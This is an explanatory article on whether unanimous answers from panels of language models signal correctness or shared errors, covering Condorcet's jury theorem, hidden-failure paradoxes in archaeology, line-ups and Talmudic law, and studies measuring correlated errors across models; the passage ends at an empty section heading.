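# Unanimous agreement across language models as a sign of shared errors

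## Why agreement between language models is used as a check

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Having a person check every answer takes up most of the time the model saved, so many researchers and companies instead put the same question to several models, often from different developers, and see whether the answers match.

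Suppose a system sends one question to a *panel* of four models. The panel is *unanimous* when every model gives the same final answer. The system accepts unanimous answers and refers all other cases to a person. This lets people spend their time only on disputed cases, but it also means that nobody checks the unanimous answers.

Reviewing only the cases where models disagree can greatly reduce reviewers' work. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four openly available models read passages from 15,600 annual reports that American companies filed between 2000 and 2025. Each model had to flag any report that disclosed a numerical limit in a debt contract, such as a promise to a lender to keep a leverage ratio below 4. The four models agreed on about 89% of the reports, so a process that sent only disagreements to a reviewer would have accepted the models' answers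 for all of those reports without review.

### Where people use it

Agreement between models is most commonly used in labelling data. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a labelling system with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which their developers have since replaced. The models sorted code snippets at four levels of difficulty. The system kept labels when all three models agreed and sent cases of disagreement or low confidence to a person.

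| Task | Sent to a person | Accuracy of agreed labels | Best single model, all snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this JavaScript? | 0% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Is this web development? | 6.7% | 95.2% | 92.9% |
| Which of five categories? | 33.3% | 91.5% | 85.7% |
| Propose a new category | 67.2% | 83.6% | 45.2% |

The margins of error on the last two figures for agreed labels are wide, at 8.5 and 11.7 points. Still, the pattern helps explain why people like the method: as the task got harder, the models disagreed more, and more of the work went to people. But on the hardest task, about one agreed label in six was wrong, which missed the 90% standard that Yuan and colleagues had set for automatic labelling. Their system also drew random samples of agreed labels for checking, which the agreement rule alone does not require.

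Other projects use disagreement mainly to decide which cases experts examine. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to select cases from tutoring transcripts for experts to study when they revise the labelling instructions. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses it to check existing labels. Two human adjudicators saw a case only if the dataset's label and those from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all match. For literature reviews, *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends running several models and sampling the studies on which they differ. It also warns that some misunderstandings persist across models, and sampling the disagreements would miss those.

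Agreement is also used in grading. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models, and evaluators often combine several judgments to make the grade steadier. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design software specifications, collected nine LLM judgments on each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. All nine agreed on 85.8% of the yes-or-no decisions. A single judgment matched one human reviewer 91.3% of the time and another 88.5%. Taking the majority of the nine raised those figures to 92.4% and 89.7%, a small gain for nine times as many judgments.

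Software developers also use agreement between models to review code. *The Star Chamber*, a tool that Mozilla.ai described in February 2026, sends the same code to models from several companies and sorts the problems they report. Problems that every model flags get the highest confidence and appear first, while a problem that only one model flags may be an insight or noise. Agreement only ranks the advice here, and the developer still decides. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a similar feature called Model Council, which gives one research question to GPT and Claude models and summarises where their reports agree, so that users can choose "with higher confidence".

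A system can also use agreement to decide when to decline to answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, treats a unanimous panel as a sign of a trustworthy answer and a split panel as a reason to escalate. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a variant that needs less computation. The second model only reads the first model's answer, and the system measures how improbable that answer is under the second model's predictions. If it is very improbable, the system can abstain or pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

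### The argument from independence

Suppose that three models each err on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and that their errors are *independent*, meaning that a mistake by one model makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. All three are then wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the questions, or 1 in 1,000, and all three are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The models therefore agree on 73% of the questions, and only about 1 in 730 of those unanimous answers is wrong, compared with 1 in 10 answers from a single model. A person has to check only the other 27%. With more than two possible answers, unanimous errors should be even rarer, because models that err independently may choose different wrong answers.

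The idea is much older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about groups that vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form, which has two conditions:

- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.
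- Independence: whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. At *p* = 0.9, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. As voters are added, the share of correct votes settles near *p*, which is above one half. If *p* is below one half, the share settles below one half too, and a larger jury does worse than a single voter. Condorcet's theorem is about majorities, and accepting only unanimous answers is stricter, but the case for either rule rests on the same two conditions.

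Competence is fairly easy to check using questions with known answers. Independence is harder to check, because common causes can make votes statistically dependent even when voters do not influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual assumption, that a lack of influence makes votes independent, as a tempting mistake. Jurors who vote by secret ballot, for example, still hear the same witnesses, share a language and concepts, and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others got it wrong too. *Correlated errors* are errors that fall on the same questions more often than independence would predict.

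The language models on a panel answer separately but are independent in few other ways. In the default mode of *The Star Chamber*, each model reviews the code without seeing what the others wrote. *The Star Chamber* counts a shared finding as strong evidence because the models are "independently-trained", but they all read the same code and instructions. Gun compares such a panel to four witnesses, whose matching testimony is persuasive if each saw the event separately but much weaker if all four watched through one window. In Gun's own pipeline, fixed rules selected the passages that the models read, typically about 12% of a document, so no model could report a clause that the rules had left out.

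If we hold fixed everything the voters share, including the misleading witness, their remaining errors may well be independent, which would satisfy the independence condition. But in cases where the witness misleads, each voter is probably wrong more often than right, so the competence condition fails and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and holds that the two conditions are almost never justified together.

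### Asking one model many times, or several models once

*Self-consistency* is agreement among repeated samples of a single model, while *cross-model agreement* is agreement between separately trained models, usually from different developers. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of panel the inner crowd and the outer crowd.

Self-consistency, which compares a single model's answers to the same problem, came first. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model work through each problem up to 40 times, with some randomness in the wording and steps, and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem can be solved correctly in several ways, all giving the same answer, while faulty attempts are less likely to agree. On GSM8K, a set of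 school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy also tended to be higher when more of the samples agreed, so low agreement could warn of a wrong answer.

Resampling a model does not expose an error that the model repeats every time. Gorbett and Jana distinguish this failure, in which the model is wrong but certain, from one in which the model is unsure, so its samples vary and the user gets some warning. In their example, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Nothing in its own output would have exposed the mistake, but Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer, assigned that date a low probability.

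People expect agreement between models from different developers to be a safer check because the models differ in training data, starting weights and later tuning. Their mistakes should therefore scatter across different answers, while more of them agree on the correct one. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, chose five small models from different companies for this reason, though they granted that the training data probably overlapped. One model's wrong answers drew more disagreement from the others than its right answers did, and the gap was widest when that model was most consistent with itself, which is where self-consistency can't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

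Liu's results are the strongest evidence for using agreement between models as a check. One model, Qwen3-235B, generated twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and different methods then chose among them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, self-consistency chose a correct solution for 11. A panel that added DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 did so for 17, which was every problem that had a correct candidate. Thirty problems is a small test, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage shrank to 2.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) hints at a similar benefit for labelling. It compared LLM and human labels on harmful election posts and found that a majority vote of three models helped most when the models came from different families.

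Wang and colleagues also tried mixing models in 2022, and found that it did much worse than resampling one model. Their models scored anywhere from 4% to 60% on the same arithmetic problems, so they were far from the equally competent jurors Condorcet assumed. Some systems now use agreement both within and across models. *ReviewMap* (2026), which labels comments in scientific peer reviews, runs Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super three times each, then takes a vote within each model and another across the three. Voting within a model removes random slips, but only the vote across models can catch an error that one model makes every time, and only if the other models do not share it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that errors correlate strongly across model families as well as within them.

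### Three claims about unanimity

It would be easy to go from here to the view that agreement is a bad sign. Writers on the subject do slide between positions. Engelland, in *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, writes that agreement between models "often signals shared blind spots, not truth", and later tells executives that when their AI advisers agree, "that's your green light". At least three claims are in circulation:

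- (a) Unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be if the models erred independently.
- (b) A unanimous answer is less likely to be right than a contested one.
- (c) Unanimity is a warning only in combination with other facts, such as a hard or ambiguous question.

Claim (a) does not imply claim (b), as a small calculation shows. Suppose the three earlier models still each err on 10% of yes-or-no questions, but a few trick questions mislead all three. On the rest, the models err independently, at whatever rate keeps each model's overall error rate at 10%.

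| Trick questions | Panel unanimous | Unanimous answers right | Majority right when the panel splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 78.0% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 85.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% |

If 2% of the questions are trick questions, about 1 unanimous answer in 38 is wrong, compared with 1 in 730 if errors were independent. Agreement is then much weaker evidence, but a unanimous answer is still more likely to be right than the majority answer of a split panel. At 5%, the unanimous answer is slightly less likely to be right. The panel also agrees more often as the share of trick questions rises, so a high rate of agreement is not reassuring. These numbers are invented, and real panels may behave differently, but the example shows that establishing that errors are correlated establishes only (a).

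Evidence for (a) comes from counting how often models err on the same questions and comparing that with the product of their separate error rates. Evidence for (b) requires checking one panel's unanimous and contested answers against the truth before any person corrects them. In the five-category task of Yuan and colleagues, the cases that went to a person ended up 100% right and the agreed ones 91.5%. These figures don't support (b), because the 100% measures the reviewers' work.

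Testing claim (c) requires measuring the accuracy of unanimous answers separately for each kind of question, using kinds that a system can recognise without already having the answer. The difficulty levels in the same study allow a partial test. Agreed labels were right 99.1% of the time on the easiest task and 83.6% on the hardest, so difficulty clearly made agreement less reliable. But on the hardest cases, where the best single model was right only 45.2% of the time, an agreed label was still much more likely to be right than an arbitrary one, so agreement was not a warning of error.

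## When full agreement should raise trust and when it should lower it

If advisers err independently, more agreement should always raise trust. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that on yes-or-no questions, if each of *n* independent advisers is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the panel is unanimously wrong (q/p)ⁿ times as often as it is unanimously right. At 90% accuracy, going from three advisers to five divides this ratio by 81. But a user who sees only the votes can't tell whether a particular unanimous answer is right.

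Correlation between voters can slow the rise in trust as more of them agree, without reversing it. One more matching vote counts against an answer only if the voters share a particular kind of failure. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) identifies that kind of failure, using examples from archaeology, criminal law and cryptography.

### The Roman pot

Suppose archaeologists in Britain dig up a Roman-era pot that is equally likely to have been made locally or imported from Italy. British clay, unlike Italian clay, contains a trace element, and a test for it gives the wrong result 30% of the time. A British pot therefore tests positive 70% of the time and an Italian pot 30%. Each positive result multiplies the odds of British origin by 7/3, so after five in a row the probability is 98.6%.

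Now suppose that a few workshops added the same element to their pots when making them. These pots make up 1% of all finds, half of them are British, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from. The archaeologists can't tell which pots these are. Gunn and colleagues call this a hidden failure state, in which the test still gives results but they no longer depend on where the pot was made.

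To find the probability of British origin, we count how often each kind of pot would produce the results. Ordinary British and ordinary Italian pots each make up 49.5% of finds, and contaminated British and contaminated Italian pots each make up 0.5%. The fractions of all pots that are of each origin and test positive *n* times in a row are:

- British: 0.495 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ
- Italian: 0.495 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ

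The probability that the pot is British is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. With five tests, it is 0.0861 / (0.0861 + 0.0042), or 95.4%.

| Positive tests in a row | Probability of British origin | Probability of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 91.1% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 75.5% |
| 30 | 51.3% | 97.4% |

Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests in a row and then falls towards 50%. An uncontaminated British pot tests positive ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time, while a contaminated pot does so 35% of the time. The longer the unbroken run, the more likely the pot is contaminated, and a contaminated pot is as likely to be Italian as British.

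### The condition for falling trust

The turning point comes after the fifth test, when another positive result becomes very slight evidence that the pot is Italian. By then, 71% of the Italian pots that have tested positive every time are contaminated, because most of the ordinary ones have already tested negative at least once. The sixth test will be positive for 72.6% of these Italian pots, but for only 70.7% of the British pots that have tested positive every time, most of which are ordinary.

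Confidence can fall this way only if the hidden failure produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. Here contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time, and ordinary British pots 70%. If contaminated pots tested positive only 60% of the time, confidence would rise with every positive result. At the 90% rate, even rare contamination eventually makes confidence fall, though how common it is affects when the fall begins.

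In the University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), a press release about the research, Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, gave a case where the condition fails. Thirteen witnesses who saw a criminal briefly are unlikely to all pick the same person, so their agreement is suspicious. But if the suspect had held them hostage for a month, we would expect them all to agree on who the kidnapper was. The truth would then produce agreement almost every time, so a hidden failure could not produce it much more often.

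If a failure would produce agreement as reliably as the truth would, trust levels off as agreement grows. Gunn and colleagues' example is the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic software uses to check whether a number is prime. The test always accepts a prime, and each round accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should bring the chance of a false acceptance down to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of such an error at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is vastly larger than 2⁻¹²⁸. Extra rounds eventually add nothing because they can't distinguish a prime from a non-prime tested by a broken program.

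The final level of trust depends on how often the answer is right when the failure occurs. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If contaminated pots still tested positive slightly more often when they were British, confidence would fall for a while and then rise back towards certainty, because even a poor test provides strong evidence when there are enough results.

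Unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence from language models than from the archaeologists. A shared misconception always leads to a wrong answer, so if it produces agreement more reliably than knowledge does, trust in a unanimous answer should fall towards zero as more models agree. But models can also agree with little independent judgment and still be right, because they all memorised the same correct answer.

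### Police line-ups and Gelman's objection

Gunn and colleagues applied the same model to police line-ups, in which a witness looks at a suspect among several other people and tries to identify the culprit. They took witnesses' error rates from an experiment with a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, witnesses failed to identify him 48% of the time. When he was absent, 80% of witnesses picked someone. If those picks are spread evenly over six people, each witness has about a 13% chance of choosing an innocent suspect.

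They then assumed that a small share of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the staff drop hints, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. They also assumed that half of all suspects are guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications and falls to about 52% after thirteen. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at 99.7% after five identifications and falls only to 97.7% after ten, though ten are still weaker evidence than three.

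In a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the mathematics interesting but did not believe a news report that unanimous witnesses become no more reliable than a random guess. He wrote, "I don't see any actual data on police lineups," and suspected that the result depended on an assumption of independence.

I would limit the objection to the quantities that make confidence fall, which, unlike the witnesses' error rates, do not come from an experiment.

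Gunn and colleagues chose the 1% rate of biased line-ups and the 90% identification rate for illustration. The "random guess" result also assumes that half the suspects in biased line-ups are guilty. Gunn and colleagues suspected that biased line-ups are more common than 1%, which would strengthen the effect. They also acknowledged that police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others, which would weaken it. One commenter on Gelman's post doubted that line-ups ever have enough witnesses for the fall to matter.

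Another commenter pointed out that this failure "doesn't require anything done wrong." If the suspect has a striking feature that human face recognition picks up easily, witnesses may all choose that person by mistake. A reply added that such a feature can also help witnesses agree on the guilty person. If one of two suspects is blond and the other has black hair, a hundred matching identifications may mean that everyone saw blond hair.

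Language models share failures of this innocent kind. Liu describes a chemistry question on which all four models gave an enthalpy of formation of 1900 kJ/mol, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. The models had all followed the usual convention of reporting such values per mole, so their shared answer was marked wrong.

Gelman's objection does not refute the mathematics. Trust can fall as agreement grows, but whether it does in line-ups depends on how often they are biased and how strongly the bias influences witnesses, both of which need to be measured.

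### The court that could not convict unanimously

Gunn and colleagues found an ancient precedent in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. In Sefaria's online translation, Rav Kahana rules that if every judge of a Sanhedrin, or rabbinic court, votes to convict in a capital case, the court acquits the defendant.

Gunn and colleagues modeled a court of 23 judges, each of whom votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. In a biased trial, each votes to convict 95% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of trials are biased and half of defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is 99% when 20 judges convict, 95% when 21 do, 79% when 22 do and 59% when all 23 do. The probability starts falling before the court reaches unanimity, so a rule that excludes only unanimous verdicts still accepts some doubtful ones.

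It is less clear that the rabbis had anything like this in mind. The Talmud's stated reason is procedural: judges must wait overnight before convicting, in case one of them thinks of a defence, and a court in which nobody favours acquittal will not find one. Glatt (2013), in *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud*, collects several competing explanations:

- Meir Halevi Abulafia, a medieval scholar, read the word usually translated as "acquit" as "send away", so that the court executes the defendant at once. On this reading, unanimity is the strongest proof of guilt.
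- Zvi Hirsh Chajes, in the nineteenth century, suspected collusion, since good judges should be able to argue for either side.
- Judah Loew, in the sixteenth, held that a court that does not look for evidence of innocence is not acting as a court.
- Menachem Mendel Schneerson and Menachem Mendel Morgenstern based their explanations on punishment as a way of cleansing the soul, which has nothing to do with doubt about guilt.

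Commentators also disagree about whether the rule covered courts of 23 or only the Great Sanhedrin of 71.

The statistical reading does have some rabbinic support. *If They All Convicted Him — He Is Acquitted*, a rabbi's answer to a question about the rule, gives bias as the accepted explanation, because almost every case has some aspect that a judge could view more leniently, and at least one of 23 judges should see it. Feldman, on a Times of Israel blog, reports an objection to such readings. The judges may have debated the case at length before they all agreed, which should make their verdict especially reliable. Some reply that Maimonides, the medieval codifier, wrote of a court that "opened with" a judgment of guilt, which suggests agreement before any debate.

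In *When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, Dewan defends the rule as a protection against corruption. In Dewan's model, a powerful person may have captured the court, and a captured court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. In a free court, the judges vote independently. Suppose there are 23 judges, each right 75% of the time when free, and a 1% chance of capture. A free court would unanimously convict a guilty defendant only 0.13% of the time, so a unanimous conviction usually comes from a captured court and multiplies the odds of guilt by just 1.13. A single dissent shows that the court is free, and a 22-to-1 vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by about 10 billion.

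That figure depends on captured courts never staging a dissent. If they had one judge dissent in a tenth of cases, the figure would drop to about 11. Dewan shows that the rule still holds if staged dissent is rare enough, and limits the argument to courts where a captor needs a guaranteed conviction. A government that packs a constitutional court needs only a majority and can tolerate dissent, so unanimity there is no special sign of capture.

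### A panel of language models

For language models, the corresponding failure is a trick question like those in the earlier example of three models. Suppose that a panel answers questions with four options, and that 5% are trick questions that trigger a shared misconception. On these, each model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. On the other 95%, each model is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, and its errors scatter evenly over the three wrong options. A panel of *n* models can then be unanimous in three ways:

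- All are right: 0.95 × aⁿ + 0.05 × 0.1ⁿ
- All share the misconception: 0.05 × 0.9ⁿ
- All happen to make the same ordinary error: 0.95 × 3 × ((1 − a)/3)ⁿ

The probability that a unanimous answer is right equals the first quantity divided by the sum of all three. The row for one model gives its accuracy over all questions.

| Models, all agreeing | *a* = 60% | *a* = 80% | *a* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
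| 1 | 57.5% | 76.5% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 91.3% | 96.1% |
| 7 | 52.6% | 89.3% | 96.5% |
| 9 | 33.1% | 86.8% | 96.9% |

At *a* = 60%, trust peaks at three models, and by nine a unanimous answer is wrong two times out of three. At *a* = 95%, trust keeps rising, though slowly. The difference arises because the misconception leads each model to the same wrong answer 90% of the time. As models are added, unanimity therefore increasingly favors the correct answer when *a* is 95%, and the misconception when *a* is 60% or 80%. At 80%, though, the effect is small for panels of ordinary size, with trust dropping by less than two percentage points between three models and five.

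The same comparison determines whether a dissenting vote should raise trust in the majority answer. With five models at *a* = 60%, a unanimous answer is right 71% of the time and a four-to-one answer 92%. The models often disagree on ordinary questions here but seldom on trick questions, so a dissenting vote suggests that the question is ordinary. Claim (b), that a unanimous answer is less likely to be right than a contested one, is therefore true at *a* = 60%. It is false at *a* = 95%, because the unanimous answer is right 96% of the time and the four-to-one answer 92%.

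This example treats all ordinary questions as equally hard, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a third of them are easy, with each model right 98% of the time, and the rest are hard, with each model right 41% of the time. Average accuracy on ordinary questions is still 60%, but trust in a unanimous answer now rises with the size of the panel, from 87% with three models to 91% with five and 93% with nine. When large panels agree on the right answer, the question is mostly an easy one, and models agree on the truth on easy questions more reliably than they agree on the misconception. So trust is unlikely to fall as panels grow over a mixed workload with plenty of easy questions, and more likely to fall within a batch of uniformly hard ones. This fits claim (c), that unanimity is a warning only in combination with other facts, better than it fits claim (b).

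For medical questions, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) checks whether the reasons models give for identical answers support one another, and whether the agreement survives a search for evidence against it.

Assuming that ordinary errors scatter evenly makes the panel's agreement look more trustworthy than it should. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure measures how often wrong answers match once models have erred, not how often models err together. The 90% in the example is the chance that a trick question misleads any one model.

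Adding votes makes whichever answer is ahead more likely to win, and concentrated errors can put a wrong answer ahead. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) defines a question's margin as the models' average chance of giving the right answer minus their average chance of giving the most popular wrong one. With four options and evenly scattered errors, the right answer leads whenever average accuracy is above 25%. If 87% of the wrong answers fall on one option, accuracy has to be above 46.5%. On the trick questions in the example, the margin is 10% minus 90%, so a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) similarly finds that the accuracy of very large ensembles depends only on how deceptive the question is.

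Deciding whether full agreement should raise or lower trust in a real panel requires measuring how often questions tend to mislead the models in the same way, how likely each model is to be misled by such a question, and how accurate the models are on similar questions that don't have this effect. These figures can't be worked out from the rate of agreement alone.

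## How often different models make the same mistake

Two models can agree often without sharing any mistakes, because both are usually right. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%, of the questions. If each is right half the time, they agree on only 33.3%. In both cases, the models share no more errors than chance would produce.

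To measure shared mistakes, researchers set aside the questions that both models get right. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, split what remains into two quantities:

- Joint failure: of the questions that at least one model gets wrong, the share that both get wrong.
- Error agreement: of the questions that both get wrong, the share on which they give the same wrong answer.

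Suppose two models answer 100 questions. At least one model is wrong on 40 of them, both are wrong on 16, and they give the same wrong answer on 10. Joint failure is then 40% (16 of 40) and error agreement is 62.5% (10 of 16). Their product is 25%, the share of the 40 questions on which comparing the two answers would not reveal an error. Even high error agreement does little harm if the models are rarely wrong together.

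### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covers proprietary and open models and uses MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models and uses harder questions, most with ten options.

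| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Error agreement expected by chance | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Average error agreement observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

"Chance" here means that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because Meta built them from related components. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A panel that included both would in effect count one model twice.

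Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how error agreement varies with each characteristic of a pair of models, holding the other characteristics fixed. The figures below the first row are percentage points to add to the figure in that row.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers, average accuracy | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
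| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 | +5.0 |

On the Hugging Face questions, models with different developers and different architectures chose the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong, three times the chance rate. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. Models of similar size also agreed more often when both were wrong. Together, the characteristics in the regressions explained 61% of the variation in this agreement between pairs of models on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face.

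More accurate models make fewer errors, so they may share fewer in total even though their wrong answers match more often. In a separate regression on questions that at least one model got wrong, HELM pairs of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer 24% of the time, and pairs one standard deviation more accurate did so about 32% of the time. So as models improve, a second model has fewer errors to catch but misses a larger share of them.

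The regressions also allow a rough estimate of how often models agree on a wrong answer. A typical HELM pair from different developers gave the same answer to 69% of all questions. The other figures imply that both models were right on about 59% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on about 10%, so about one in seven of their shared answers was wrong.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but newer ones also tend to get the same questions wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and calculated the correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they get exactly the same questions wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

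| Average error correlation | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Here too, sharing a developer made only a modest difference.

### Similarity beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models on all the questions, including those both models got right, and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another gives the reverse, CAPA counts them as similar even though their answers differ, because their probabilities are almost the same.

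For questions with *k* options, the calculation has three steps:

- Observed agreement: for each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. Then average the totals over all questions.
- Chance agreement: a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right option.
- CAPA: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

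Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 80% to the right option on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or 65.3%. If their observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both tests, the more accurate models had clearly higher CAPA. They warned that as mistakes become harder for people to find, people may rely more on models to check one another, while the models' mistakes become more alike. They also found that LLM judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

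Question difficulty could also explain this trend. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so most of their errors fall on hard ones, which may have more tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure does not account for this. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models got them right, found that CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest, and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend. But their calculation of chance agreement uses average accuracy and ignores differences in difficulty between questions, which matters a great deal.

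### Three models forecasting the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reported an even higher correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the answers might have been in their training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 after removing 154 suspect questions.

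Spiro compared this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concluded that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one. The human range comes from a 2014 paper, not from people answering these questions. The measure also has a problem, because each error in a pair is a forecast minus the same outcome. If an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely has a large negative error, even if they reached their forecasts independently.

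Suppose two forecasters predict a set of events, half of which happen. Each forecaster gives every event a probability of either 75% or 25%, and is on the correct side of 50% for three quarters of them. Their mistakes are independent given the outcome.

Each forecaster's average error is −0.375 when an event happens and +0.375 when it doesn't. The covariance of their errors is therefore 0.375², or 0.141. The variance of each forecaster's errors is 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.141 / 0.1875, or 0.75.

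These forecasters share nothing except the outcomes, yet their errors correlate almost as strongly as the models' did. They are also about as accurate, with an average squared error of 0.1875, compared with 0.183 for GPT-4o, 0.182 for Gemini and 0.161 for Claude. A second forecast still adds information. An event happens 75% of the time when one forecaster gives it a 75% chance, and 90% of the time when both do.

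So a correlation of 0.77 does not show that the three models are nearly equivalent to a single model. They may still share errors that the outcomes don't explain. If the forecasters in the example gave only forecasts of 90% or 10%, with the same average squared error, their correlation would be about 0.4. To separate shared errors from the effect of the outcomes, a researcher could compare the models' forecasts within two groups, events that happened and events that did not, and do the same for individual people on the same questions.

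Spiro has better evidence of a shared error in the models' average forecasts. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

The same caution applies to a third dataset in Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' errors had correlations of around 0.65, but for each résumé, every model's error was the difference between its rating and the same human rating. If the human rater was unusually harsh about one résumé, all the models would seem too generous.

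### How question difficulty changes the baseline

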